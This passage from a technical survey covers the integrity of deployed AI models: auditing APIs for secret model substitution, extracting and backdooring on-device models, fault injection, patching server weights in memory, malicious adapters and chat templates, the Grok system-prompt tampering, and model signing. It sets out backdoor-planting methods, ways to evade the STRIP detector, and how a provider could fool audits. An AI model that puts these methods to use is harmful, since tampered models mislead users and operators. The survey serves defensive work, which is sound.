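for every prompt x and every possible reply y. The left side is the probability that the service gives reply y to prompt x, and the right side is the probability that the claimed model would. An auditor collects replies from both and asks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

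A provider can make this harder by substituting only some of the time:

P_served = (1 − q) × P_claimed + q × P_cheap

An intermediary can send only some requests to a cheaper model. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a test that compared replies token by token did no better than chance when a quantised model answered 20% of requests. Asking the model for its name works even less well against a careful cheat, because a quantised copy gives the same name as the original and a hidden instruction can make another model give a false one.

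### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers a more sensitive test for models whose weights are public. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model locally and proceeds as follows.

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the service once, and to the local copy 100 times with the same settings.
2. Score all 101 replies with the local copy. For each token in a reply, find its position when the local copy orders all possible tokens from most to least likely. Then average the logarithms of these positions. A reply made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
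3. Find where the service's reply falls among the local ones:

   r = (L + U × T) / m

L is the number of local replies with a lower score, T is the number with the same score, U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and m is 100. If the service's reply scores higher than 63 local replies and ties with none, r is 0.63.
4. Repeat with 100 different prompts. If the models are the same, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the models probably differ.

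To measure the bunching, Zhu and colleagues sort the n values of r and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

The sum compares each sorted value r(i) with its position in a perfectly even spread. The auditor reports a difference if an honest service would produce a statistic this large less than 5% of the time.

One audit takes 100 paid calls and 10,000 short local replies. Zhu and colleagues averaged the chance of detection over substitution rates from 0% to 100%. This average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for copies with 4-bit weights, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, it was about 0.05, no better than the test's allowed false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits were much easier to detect, at 0.86 to 0.90.

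A detected difference isn't proof of fraud. One hosting company's service left out the space at the start of each reply. An older test that compared the text character by character flagged the service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%.

### Knowledge-boundary fingerprints

Zhu and colleagues' method requires a local copy of the model, which nobody outside the provider can run if the model is closed. Fang, Feng and colleagues' method (*KBF*, 2026) needs only the provider's official API. They ask about facts at the edge of what a model knows, such as the length of a little-known river. Most models get common facts right, and a model guesses differently each time about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models tend to answer differently.

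The auditor first asks the official model to propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently under different settings. Next, the auditor asks the official model all the questions again and counts how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. From this count the auditor calculates a cautious upper limit, p0, on the official model's normal rate of disagreement. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the suspect service. If it gives k mismatches in n valid answers, the auditor calculates

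P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p0)

This is the probability of at least k mismatches if the suspect service disagrees at rate p0. The service fails if that probability is below 5%. For example, if the official model disagrees with itself on 10 of 100 questions, p0 is about 19%, and the service fails with 27 or more mismatches.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. Their test raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution, or in another 30 with varied settings. This is encouraging, but with only 46 trials the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. In simulations where the substitute answered a random 15% of requests, asking the questions twice caught 95% of cases.

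An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready. Fang and colleagues tried the method on 28 endpoints across six real platforms, and seven endpoints failed.

### The audit of "shadow APIs"

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three popular ones in detail, testing eight models on each.

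Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. At one service, "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, and at two others "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B; both are small open models. On test endpoints whose real models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates hold for real services, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce fewer than one failure on average, so error alone can't explain eleven.

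The most alarming drop in quality came from three shadow APIs that LLMmap identified as serving Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 83.82% through Google's official API, but only about 37% through each of the shadow APIs. The three services may have done equally badly because they shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but the audit couldn't establish the cause. A customer who cares about accuracy should test it directly, even if the model's identity seems right.

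Accuracy tests can miss substitutions too. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

### How a dishonest provider can pass

All these tests fail if the provider recognises them and sends them to the genuine model while giving everyone else the cheap one. Cai and colleagues describe providers that keep a list of known benchmark questions or look for similar ones. In the formula for mixing, q then depends on the prompt and is zero for every prompt the auditor tries. The two distributions are the same on those prompts, so sending more of them doesn't help.

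The auditor's best response is to make test queries look like a customer's. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations and send each only once, because repetition can reveal a test. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each audit target, which makes a stored list of known test questions less useful to a provider, but they do not guarantee that the audit will work if the provider recognises the questions anyway. A provider might also treat some accounts better than others, so the bank should test from the account its assistant uses, at ordinary times and among ordinary requests.

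Passing a substitution test also doesn't rule out rare tampering, because a router could use the correct model for every request and still rewrite one tool call in ten thousand.

### What signed replies would prove

Liu and colleagues want providers to sign their replies. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool call and its arguments, the reason the reply ended, and a fresh random number from the client. The client would check the signature before carrying out the call. If a router had changed "look up payment" to "release payment", the check would fail. The random number would stop the router from reusing an old signed reply. As of April 2026, they knew of no major provider that did this for tool calls.

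Signatures would also make it harder for a router to swap models, because it couldn't forge the expensive provider's signature on an answer from a small open model. The client would have to reject any unsigned reply, since a router could otherwise remove the signature. The client would also have to wait for the signature before acting, whereas some agents start on a tool call while the rest of the reply is still arriving.

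A valid signature wouldn't show that the provider had received the client's real question because, as Fastowski and colleagues point out, an intermediary can alter the question and obtain a genuine signed answer to the altered version. The provider could fix this by including a fingerprint of the request in the signature, so the client can check it against what it sent. Signatures can't protect secrets in the request, because the intermediary reads them before the provider signs anything.

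A signature also would not prove that the provider had run the model it named. A dishonest provider could sign a cheap model's answer under an expensive model's name. To rule this out, the provider could run the model itself in protected hardware and let clients check the code and weights through attestation. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small Llama model's throughput by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. However, the TEE.fail researchers showed that stolen attestation keys can also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips, so a provider with physical access to its own servers could fake the attestation.

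## Models on phones, embedded boards and vehicles

Anyone can buy a phone, whereas few attackers can get physical access to a rented server. The buyer can copy a model file from the phone, study it, change it and reinstall it without the provider seeing. The same is true of embedded boards, the small computers inside products such as cameras and cars.

However, having one device doesn't give an attacker control of anyone else's. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), says it is fairly practical to take apart an app on one's own phone, but much harder to control what a victim's phone receives as input or runs. The routes into a device therefore differ in difficulty and in how many other devices one success reaches.

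| Route | Access | Cost and skill | Devices reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file in an app | A copy of the app | Low cost, moderate skill | A stolen model helps against every device that runs it; an altered app affects whoever installs it |
| Update channel | The network path, or the developer's release system | Varies widely | Devices on one network, or every device that takes the update |
| Debugging port or local storage | The opened device, or high privileges on it | Low cost if the port is open, moderate skill | Usually one |
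| Physical fault | The chip itself, or a position very close to it | Special equipment, high skill, practice on an identical board | One, often for a single output |

### Copying a model out of an app

An app's package contains its code, images and often its model. Anyone can unpack it on a computer and search for common model formats. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that used machine learning on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) left their models unencrypted. They deliberately used simple tools to show what a competent but not exceptional attacker could do.

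Encryption gave limited protection because an app has to decrypt its model before running it. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps on their own device and copied the decrypted models from memory, which worked for 66% of those they tried. Because developers often license ready-made models, 18 of the extracted models affected 347 apps.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. These figures don't show what share of AI apps leave models unprotected, since many apps contain no model. The review also covers DeMistify, a tool that extracts a model and generates the code needed to run it elsewhere. The tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

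Apple and Google also leave some of their own models unencrypted. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted weights in 368. Their count includes copies of the same model on different devices. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found an unencrypted model in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps Google's Messages app blur nude images.

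With a copy of the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an image will push the model towards a wrong answer. Guyomard and colleagues altered three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone, where the filter in Messages blurred all three. The same method can get an explicit picture past the filter, although for ethical reasons they didn't publish an example. Android devices share the same model, so a picture that works against one phone should work against others with the same version. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) warns more generally that knowledge from one compromised device can support large-scale attacks on devices the attacker has never touched.

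The attacker still has to get the altered input to the victim's model. That is easy for someone who sends messages. The fraudster targeting the bank chooses the payments, and could practise on the app's copy of the fraud model instead of building an imitation. Delivering an altered input is much harder with a skin cancer app, because patients photograph themselves. *SoK* (Nayan, 2024), an earlier review of model extraction, likewise concludes that not every attack is practical or works at scale.

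Hiding the model file doesn't fully protect the model. Many developers adapt a public model instead of training their own, and an attacker who identifies the public model can build a close imitation. Huang and colleagues describe such an attack, which fooled 38 of 53 Android apps.

### Putting an altered model back

An attacker can also change the extracted model and rebuild the app around it. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed how to add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or seeing its training data. They converted the model file into a graph of its calculations and attached a second, small network that looks for a trigger, such as a particular sticker. They then joined the two with ordinary arithmetic:

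output = m × attacker's answer + (1 − m) × normal answer

m is 1 if the small network detects the trigger and 0 otherwise. In photographs from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The addition delayed each answer by less than two milliseconds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, mostly because the small network sometimes detected a trigger that wasn't there.

Li and colleagues tried this on 116 Android apps, and 54 kept working with the altered model. One was a traffic sign app for drivers, which read a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "no stopping". The attack failed on the driving-assistance apps in the sample. Another 34 apps had protection against repackaging, such as a check that the app still carries its developer's signature. The attack failed on the remaining 28 for technical reasons that Li and colleagues thought an attacker could overcome. VirusTotal,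 a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps, probably because their code hadn't changed.

Android won't install an altered app as an update to the original because the signatures differ. People who already have the original therefore keep its model, and the attacker has to persuade people to install the altered app separately.

Newer attacks leave fewer traces. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, which rewrites selected weights and so doesn't need an extra network that an inspector might notice. Another attack plants a backdoor that is inactive in the full-precision model and becomes active when the developer converts the weights to 8-bit numbers for the phone. A developer who tests only the original could miss it, so the tests need to cover the converted file that users will receive. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and alter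 the code that resizes or rotates images before they reach it, which a checksum of the model file won't reveal.

### The update channel

Attackers may try to exploit the channels through which companies replace models after release. Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways models reach Apple devices. Some come with the operating system and change only when it is updated. Apple sends out experimental variants separately, and devices download other models on demand. Their study did not cover attacks on these channels.

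The easiest attack would be to intercept a download and substitute another model. Li and colleagues mention this possibility for apps that download their models while running, but didn't test it. The attacker needs a position on the network, such as control of a Wi-Fi router, and the app must fail to properly check what it receives. A successful attack affects only the devices that download the model through that network.

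Signed updates prevent an attacker from using the update process to install a tampered model. The developer signs a fingerprint of the new file with a secret key, and the device uses the matching public key to check the signature before installing the file. The device should also refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise send a genuine but outdated model with a known weakness.

Signing a model file doesn't protect devices if an intruder controls the release system or has stolen the signing key, because the intruder can then send an altered model to every device that accepts the update. This takes much more skill than unpacking an app, but a carmaker's whole fleet might install the altered model overnight. Using the same model file on several platforms exposes even more devices. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPad models in one format with their iPhone versions and found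 that all were identical, so an alteration that works on one platform would work on the other.

### Debugging ports and local storage

Engineers use a debugging port, a set of contacts on a circuit board, to pause the processor and read or change its memory. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used an on-board debugger this way to study a neural network in the middle of a calculation. If a manufacturer leaves the port open in a finished product, someone with a cheap adapter and the chip's public documentation may be able to copy the model or overwrite it. In a car, that person could be a thief, a mechanic or the owner. Overwriting the model affects one car, but a copy may help an attacker target every car of the same type. Manufacturers can disable or lock the port before sale.

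On a phone, an attacker more often gains this access through software, by jailbreaking the phone to remove the maker's restrictions. Agyemang and colleagues did this on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 and edited two of Apple's models. One model chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent. Changing 16 of the 208 bytes in its weight file reversed its choice on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the other. The other model predicts whether someone will use a widget, and a 64-byte edit changed every test answer from "not engaged" to "engaged".

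The edits got past secure boot, in which a device checks its software as it starts. The processor first runs code that can't be rewritten, and each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. On Apple devices, this chain includes a seal over the system files, including the built-in models. The virtual phone started with a valid seal, but the researchers suspended the phone afterwards and found no later check on the weights. When they restarted it, the original answers returned.

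An intruder with the highest ordinary privileges on a normal iPhone could read these models but not rewrite them, because the seal would still be in force. According to Agyemang and colleagues, someone who also controls the start-up process could probably make an edit survive a restart. They tested the models directly and never saw an Apple service act on an altered answer. They didn't report this weakness to Apple because exploiting it requires such deep access.

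Li and colleagues point out that when an Android app keeps its model in shared storage, a malicious app on the same phone could look for the model and replace it without a jailbreak or physical access. They didn't test this route either. If many people installed the malicious app, it could reach all their phones.

The bank can limit the damage by using the phone's score only as a warning. A customer with an altered model then loses the warning, but the server still checks the payment. If the server instead relied on the phone to check the payment, a fraudster could get it approved just by altering their own copy of the app.

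### Voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers

A physical fault attack disturbs a chip while it stores or processes data. The attacker can briefly cut the supply voltage, which requires connecting wires to the board. The attacker can also send an electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip, which requires no contact and works through the packaging. Lasers are more precise, but Hommes and colleagues consider them less practical outside a laboratory because the attacker must open the packaging and use specialised instruments.

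An attacker can crudely damage a model's weights without an expensive laboratory. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) mounted a commercial pulse generator on a converted hobby 3D printer and fired single 300-volt pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of image classifiers. Each pulse changed roughly 6% to 8% of the bits in the affected block. Models with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights fell to almost random guessing, because some weights became extremely large or stopped being valid numbers. The larger 8-bit models did far better because an 8-bit weight can't leave its small fixed range. VGG-11, for example, kept roughly its normal accuracy of 68%.

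Breier and colleagues read the damaged weights back from the chip and ran the models on a separate graphics processor. This measured the corruption's effect on the models, but it did not test a complete device, which might crash or correct some of the errors. Damage on this scale would be easy to notice, since the model would get nearly everything wrong.

Hommes and colleagues designed an attack that makes a model give a specific wrong answer. The attacker must first plant a backdoor before deployment, by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. A change to one intermediate value inside the network triggers the backdoor. When a pulse or voltage glitch produces that change, the model gives the attacker's answer; otherwise it works normally. Because the input is unaltered, the attack can evade detectors that look for suspicious images. Hommes and colleagues were able to adapt the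 detectors, but only by assuming a lot about the fault in advance.

When a pulse changed the intermediate value as intended, the attack worked in 99.2% to 100% of cases on handwritten digits and in 95.3% to 100% on small colour photographs. These rates exclude pulses that miss, and an attacker may need several attempts. The researchers' microcontroller board also signalled when the target calculation began. An attacker normally wouldn't have that signal and would have to infer the timing from the chip's power use or radiation, after practising on an identical board.

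They suggest that a car under this attack could read a stop sign as a speed limit of the attacker's choice, but their experiments used a development board, not a car. The attacker would have to get equipment close to the right chip and fire it at the right moment, and would affect only one vehicle. Someone with that much access to a car could just damage it, so the method makes most sense for an attacker who wants the failure to look like an ordinary mistake.

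Commercial AI hardware is also vulnerable. According to Hommes and colleagues, an earlier team caused repeatable errors in Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in AI accelerator, in 21% of its attempts. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that earlier work on this device used several pulses in a row on a small network and didn't establish whether the faults outlasted the disturbed calculation. Software can also flip bits through Rowhammer, without any equipment near the chip.

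### Checking, encrypting and isolating the model

A device could check a model's fingerprint each time it loads the file, as well as when the device starts. Agyemang and colleagues believe this would have caught all their edits with little overhead. Protection that does more than compare fingerprints can add a longer delay. MMGuard, a tool that Huang and colleagues describe, ties a model to its app with a key and stops altered copies from running. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added 449 milliseconds to start-up on average, an increase of 50% to 69%.

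Checking the model file when it loads protects an honest user from a swapped file, but the check runs on a device the attacker may control. Someone who rebuilds the app can try to remove the check along with the original model. The check also runs only at loading, so it misses later changes in working memory and pulses that disturb a calculation. A fault can make a processor skip an instruction, so a well-timed one might even make it skip the check.

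Similarly, encryption protects a stored file from someone who merely unpacks the app, but leaves the weights readable in memory once the app runs, as *TZ-LLM* (2025) points out. Developers can scramble a model's structure and weights to make the memory copy harder to use. In one test that Huang and colleagues cite, scrambling reduced the share of recoverable weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but used 28.1% more memory. The phone must still compute the right answers, so the information an attacker needs remains on the device in some form.

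Phones can also keep the decrypted model in something like an enclave, an approach called protected execution. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a normal part and a secure part, and TZ-LLM runs the whole language model in the secure part. Huang and colleagues report that with TZ-LLM, users wait 5.2% to 28.3% longer for the first token and 1.3% to 4.9% longer for later tokens.

Secure memory is scarce on phones, so many designs protect only part of a model and leave the rest outside in scrambled form. If the developer started from a public model, an attack called ArrowMatch can recover the private weights by comparing the scrambled ones with the public originals. Protecting the whole model avoids this weakness, but support still varies between phones and AI software.

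Isolation also does not help if the model was already backdoored when the developer installed it. TrustZone would protect the altered weights, and the backdoor would still respond to its trigger. Isolation does not stop someone from sending a misleading image through the app's normal input either.

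## Changing the files, code and settings of a running server

Altering a model on a server affects everyone who uses the service, whereas altering one on a phone usually affects only one person. The attacker may be an intruder or an employee with legitimate access, and neither needs to retrain the model. They can edit the weight file, attach a small file of extra weights, overwrite the weights in working memory, change the code around the model, or rewrite the system prompt.

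### Weight files and open registries

Many companies package a model and its software as a container image, a bundle that a server can download and run. They store these images in a registry. An attacker who can write to the registry doesn't have to break into the server. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes an attacker who uploads an altered image under an existing name, so that users and automated release systems download it in place of the original. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that fetches whichever version is labeled "latest" each time it restarts.

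For *Silent Sabotage*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet and found 8,817 apparently private registries that required no login. Based on the servers' responses, about 70% of them (6,259) seemed to accept uploads. Oliveira and Fiser didn't upload anything to check, but an independent researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded on 3,719. Oliveira and Fiser also examined 3,579 registries more closely and found 1,453 different AI models. Almost half of them were in ONNX, a format that stores weights as readable numbers and has no built-in signature to reveal tampering. The study doesn't report how many of the 1,453 models were in writable registries.

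Oliveira and Fiser then altered a model and put it back, but only in a mock-up they had built. MITRE added the study to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI. Trend Micro announced it as a case "based on a real-world data poisoning attack", whereas PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of the ATLAS record, classes it as an exercise. The second description is more accurate, because the survey found thousands of opportunities for such an attack but no victims.

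Editing weights to add a backdoor used to take some expertise. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave language models the weights of three small models and a plain description of the backdoor to add. The language models could not run the target or see any data from its task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. It changed six weights in the simplest, a digit classifier, and 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, in a news classifier. The news classifier then labelled all 1,710 test articles containing a trigger word as sports, although none were about sport. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, which a routine test would probably not flag. Four other language models also succeeded on the digit classifier, but none succeeded on all three targets.

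The attacker still needs permission to change the file. For models that anyone can download, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the likely attackers as a malicious maintainer, someone with a hijacked publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without editing the main file. With LoRA, the most common method, the server calculates with

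W′ = W + BA

W is a table of weights from the original model, and B and A are two much smaller tables from the adapter. According to Red Hat (2026), an adapter is 1–2% of the model's size, and companies rarely scan or sign these files. Attaching a malicious adapter doesn't change W on disk, so a checksum of the main weight file still matches.

Some servers can load an adapter while running. vLLM, a program for serving language models, does this through network addresses that, according to its documentation, can alter the model's behaviour. These addresses work only if the operator has turned on two settings, and the documentation advises against using the feature in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". If an operator ignores this advice, anyone who can reach the addresses may be able to change the model's replies without exploiting a flaw.

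An operator may also install a malicious adapter unknowingly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attackers who merge a backdoored adapter with a useful one. The merged adapter still does the useful job, so people download it. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users often deploy adapters after little more than a quick check that they work.

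Some newer language models have a separate table of stored knowledge, and *BadEngram* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only this table. If the developer distributes the table as its own file, the main weight file stays the same, as it does with adapters.

### Patching weights in memory

A server copies the weights from disk into working memory when it starts and normally uses that copy until it stops. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) showed that a program on the same machine could add a backdoor to the copy in memory without changing the file on disk.

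They wanted to change as few weights as possible, because sending megabytes of new weights to a victim's server might attract attention. They first took ordinary training examples, added copies that contained a trigger, such as a few white pixels in the corner of an image, and gave those copies the attacker's chosen label. Then they calculated a gradient for each weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's errors on the mixed examples. They retrained only the weights with the largest gradients:

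change ← change − η × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for all others, and η sets the size of each step. The result is a short list of new values to write over the old ones.

Changing 1,000 of the roughly 46 million weights (0.002%) in an image classifier made it give the attacker's answer for 92.8% of images with the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. A model that predicts steering angles was even easier to alter. With ten changed weights in each layer, it steered right in 99.7% of triggered images. However, Costales and colleagues counted any angle within 30 degrees of the target as a success, and the unaltered model already met that standard a third of the time.

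They also evaded STRIP, a detector that blends each input with other images and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually certain. They accounted for this certainty in the retraining so that triggered inputs looked normal to the detector, and the backdoor still worked 95.2% of the time on handwritten digits.

The attack assumes that the intruder has administrator rights on the machine and knows the model's weights. Somebody with those rights could also do other damage, such as rewriting the replies directly, so the main advantage of a live patch is concealment. Costales and colleagues point out that investigators can eventually work out what malicious code does but may never work out the purpose of a few hundred altered numbers.

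Later work reduced the access an attacker needs, though only in the laboratory. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) sent a server a malicious request that overwrote weights in the memory of its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The weights stay in that memory between requests, so one attack spoils the answers that later users receive. Overwriting 10% of the weights in the first layer of an image model with large values cut its accuracy from 93.64% to 0.09%. A weaker version that couldn't control the new values cut accuracy only to 92.78%.

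Guo and colleagues had planted the flaw that let their request through, because they knew of no exploitable one in the common AI frameworks. They thought such flaws were likely to exist, since an earlier study of 175 GPU programs had found 13 similar errors. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) presents a tool that searches for memory errors in AI frameworks.

Investigators have better tools too, provided they copy the server's memory before anyone restarts it. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that reconstructs a running model from such a copy. It recovered all 30 test models exactly. In a simulation with poisoned traffic-sign models, inspecting the recovered weights revealed the backdoor every time, with four false alarms. A test that could only send inputs to the model and read its answers found none of the backdoors. If a model isn't supposed to learn while in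 use, investigators can also compare the recovered weights with the approved file.

### Flaws in serving software

An outsider can gain control of a server through a flaw in the software that runs the model. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described a chain of such flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used serving program. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private memory area. Triton lets customers name a shared memory area for their own data, but it didn't check that the area was theirs. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name, then read and change the server's internal data. Wiz concluded that the attacker could then take over the machine, steal its models and manipulate their replies, all without logging in.

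Nvidia fixed the chain on 4 August 2025, nearly three months after Wiz reported it. Several other Triton flaws became public around the same time, and they differ in what an attacker could do with them.

| Triton flaw | Reported effect | Could it alter replies? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23319 | Running the attacker's code, tampering with data | Yes |
| CVE-2025-23317 and CVE-2025-23318 | Running the attacker's code, tampering with data | Yes |
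| CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334 | Leaking information | Only in combination with other flaws |
| CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311 | Crashing the service | Possibly, if an attacker can develop the crash into a takeover |

The first and third rows show the flaws in Wiz's chain, with their effects taken from SecurityWeek. BeyondMachines describes the pair in the second row. The last two come from Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), which describes a takeover as realistic. Researchers demonstrated another flaw, which required no login, at the hacking contest Pwn2Own. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could combine it with others to run code with full administrator rights.

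These combinations make it risky to postpone fixing a flaw on the grounds that it only leaks information. Wiz's chain began with a leaked name. The LiteLLM flaw from August 2026 leaked provider keys without altering any reply, but a thief could then use a key with editing rights to alter replies.

Such a takeover would also give an attacker the administrator access that Costales and colleagues assumed. None of these reports describes an attacker using a Triton flaw to change a model's answers in practice.

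### Code and templates around the model

A model with correct weights still gives wrong answers if the code that runs it is wrong. An intruder can replace a software library, or change a setting so that the server loads a different library or model file. Guo and colleagues found that on the Nvidia chips they studied, a program could overwrite the calculation code in GPU memory, and bit flips can sometimes alter such code as well.

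Language models also use a chat template, a small and easily overlooked program that runs on every request and arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the single text that the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes altered templates that insert hidden instructions when a user's message contains a trigger phrase. The altered files passed every automated security scan on the largest site for sharing open models. Filters that inspect the user's message can't catch the inserted instructions, because the template adds them afterwards.

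### The changes to Grok's system prompt

The system prompt takes the least technical skill to change because it is ordinary text. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as it ran on the social network X. Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

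Users noticed the strange answers, and the problem was gone after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI didn't explain how the person got such extensive access or why the change at first went unnoticed. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company also didn't say who was responsible.

It was the second such change in three months. In February, Grok's prompt had included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, blamed an employee for that change, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. The February edit seems more worrying, because people are less likely to notice a missing source than an irrelevant reply.

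IT-Online summarises three measures that xAI announced after the May incident. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. xAI had already required a review of prompt changes, but someone had got around it.

### Signing and change approval

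Model signing on servers works much like signed updates on phones. The developer signs a digest, or fingerprint, of the model file, and the server checks the signature before loading the weights. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) builds on Sigstore, a system that also ties each signature to a person's or organisation's identity and logs who signed what.

Checking large models takes time, which tempts operators to do it rarely. Gan and Ghodsi report that calculating the digest of GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, can take 26 seconds on a CPU. Their system splits the weights into blocks, calculates the blocks' digests in parallel on the GPU and combines them, which made it up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline. It can also produce a digest for each layer, which helps locate a change.

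A signature check would catch an altered image from an open registry unless the attacker had the signing key. But Gan and Ghodsi's system covers tampering only until the weights reach GPU memory, so it would miss a later live patch. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes repeating integrity checks throughout a model's life and running them in protected hardware, with attestation, so that an intruder can't easily interfere. A patch could still do harm between two checks.

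Checking the weights would not have detected the change to Grok. xAI described a change only to the prompt, which is part of the context in the formula for a deployed model's output. The weights were presumably the same before and after 3:15 a.m., so their digest would have matched and their signature would have been valid.

The operator can close this gap by signing a list of digests for everything that shapes the output:

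release = sign(weights, adapters, code, template, system prompt, settings)

If the server refuses to start when any item doesn't match the list, a new prompt needs a new signature. The server also has to check the prompt whenever someone changes it while the server is running. For the bank's fraud model, the list would include the blocking threshold.

Signing works only as well as the process for approving changes. If one employee can both edit the prompt and sign the release, the signature merely records what that employee did. The release system should require a second person's approval and prevent anyone from editing the live prompt directly. xAI's experience suggests that a review rule isn't enough if the system accepts unreviewed changes.

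Publishing prompts has a similar weakness. Someone who bypasses the review could change the prompt on the server and leave the public copy on GitHub unchanged. To detect this, the operator has to compare the digest of the prompt in use with that of the approved version.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend logging every change to a registry and raising an alert for any change that didn't come from the authorised release system. They suggest measuring how far each update moves the weights, since an unusually large or concentrated shift may indicate a backdoor. An edit as small as those in Wang and colleagues' experiments could fall below a threshold for large shifts, but when no update is scheduled, even one changed weight justifies an alert.

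## How one flipped bit changes a model

The smallest edit to a model is to flip a single bit, from 0 to 1 or back. A language model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits, and flipping one at random usually makes no noticeable difference. But flipping certain bits can leave the model unable to answer any question properly, and an attacker with a copy of the model can identify these bits.

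### What a flip does to a number

Many models store their weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent E, and 23 hold a fraction F between 0 and 1:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field E is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight from 0.5 to about 0.50000006.

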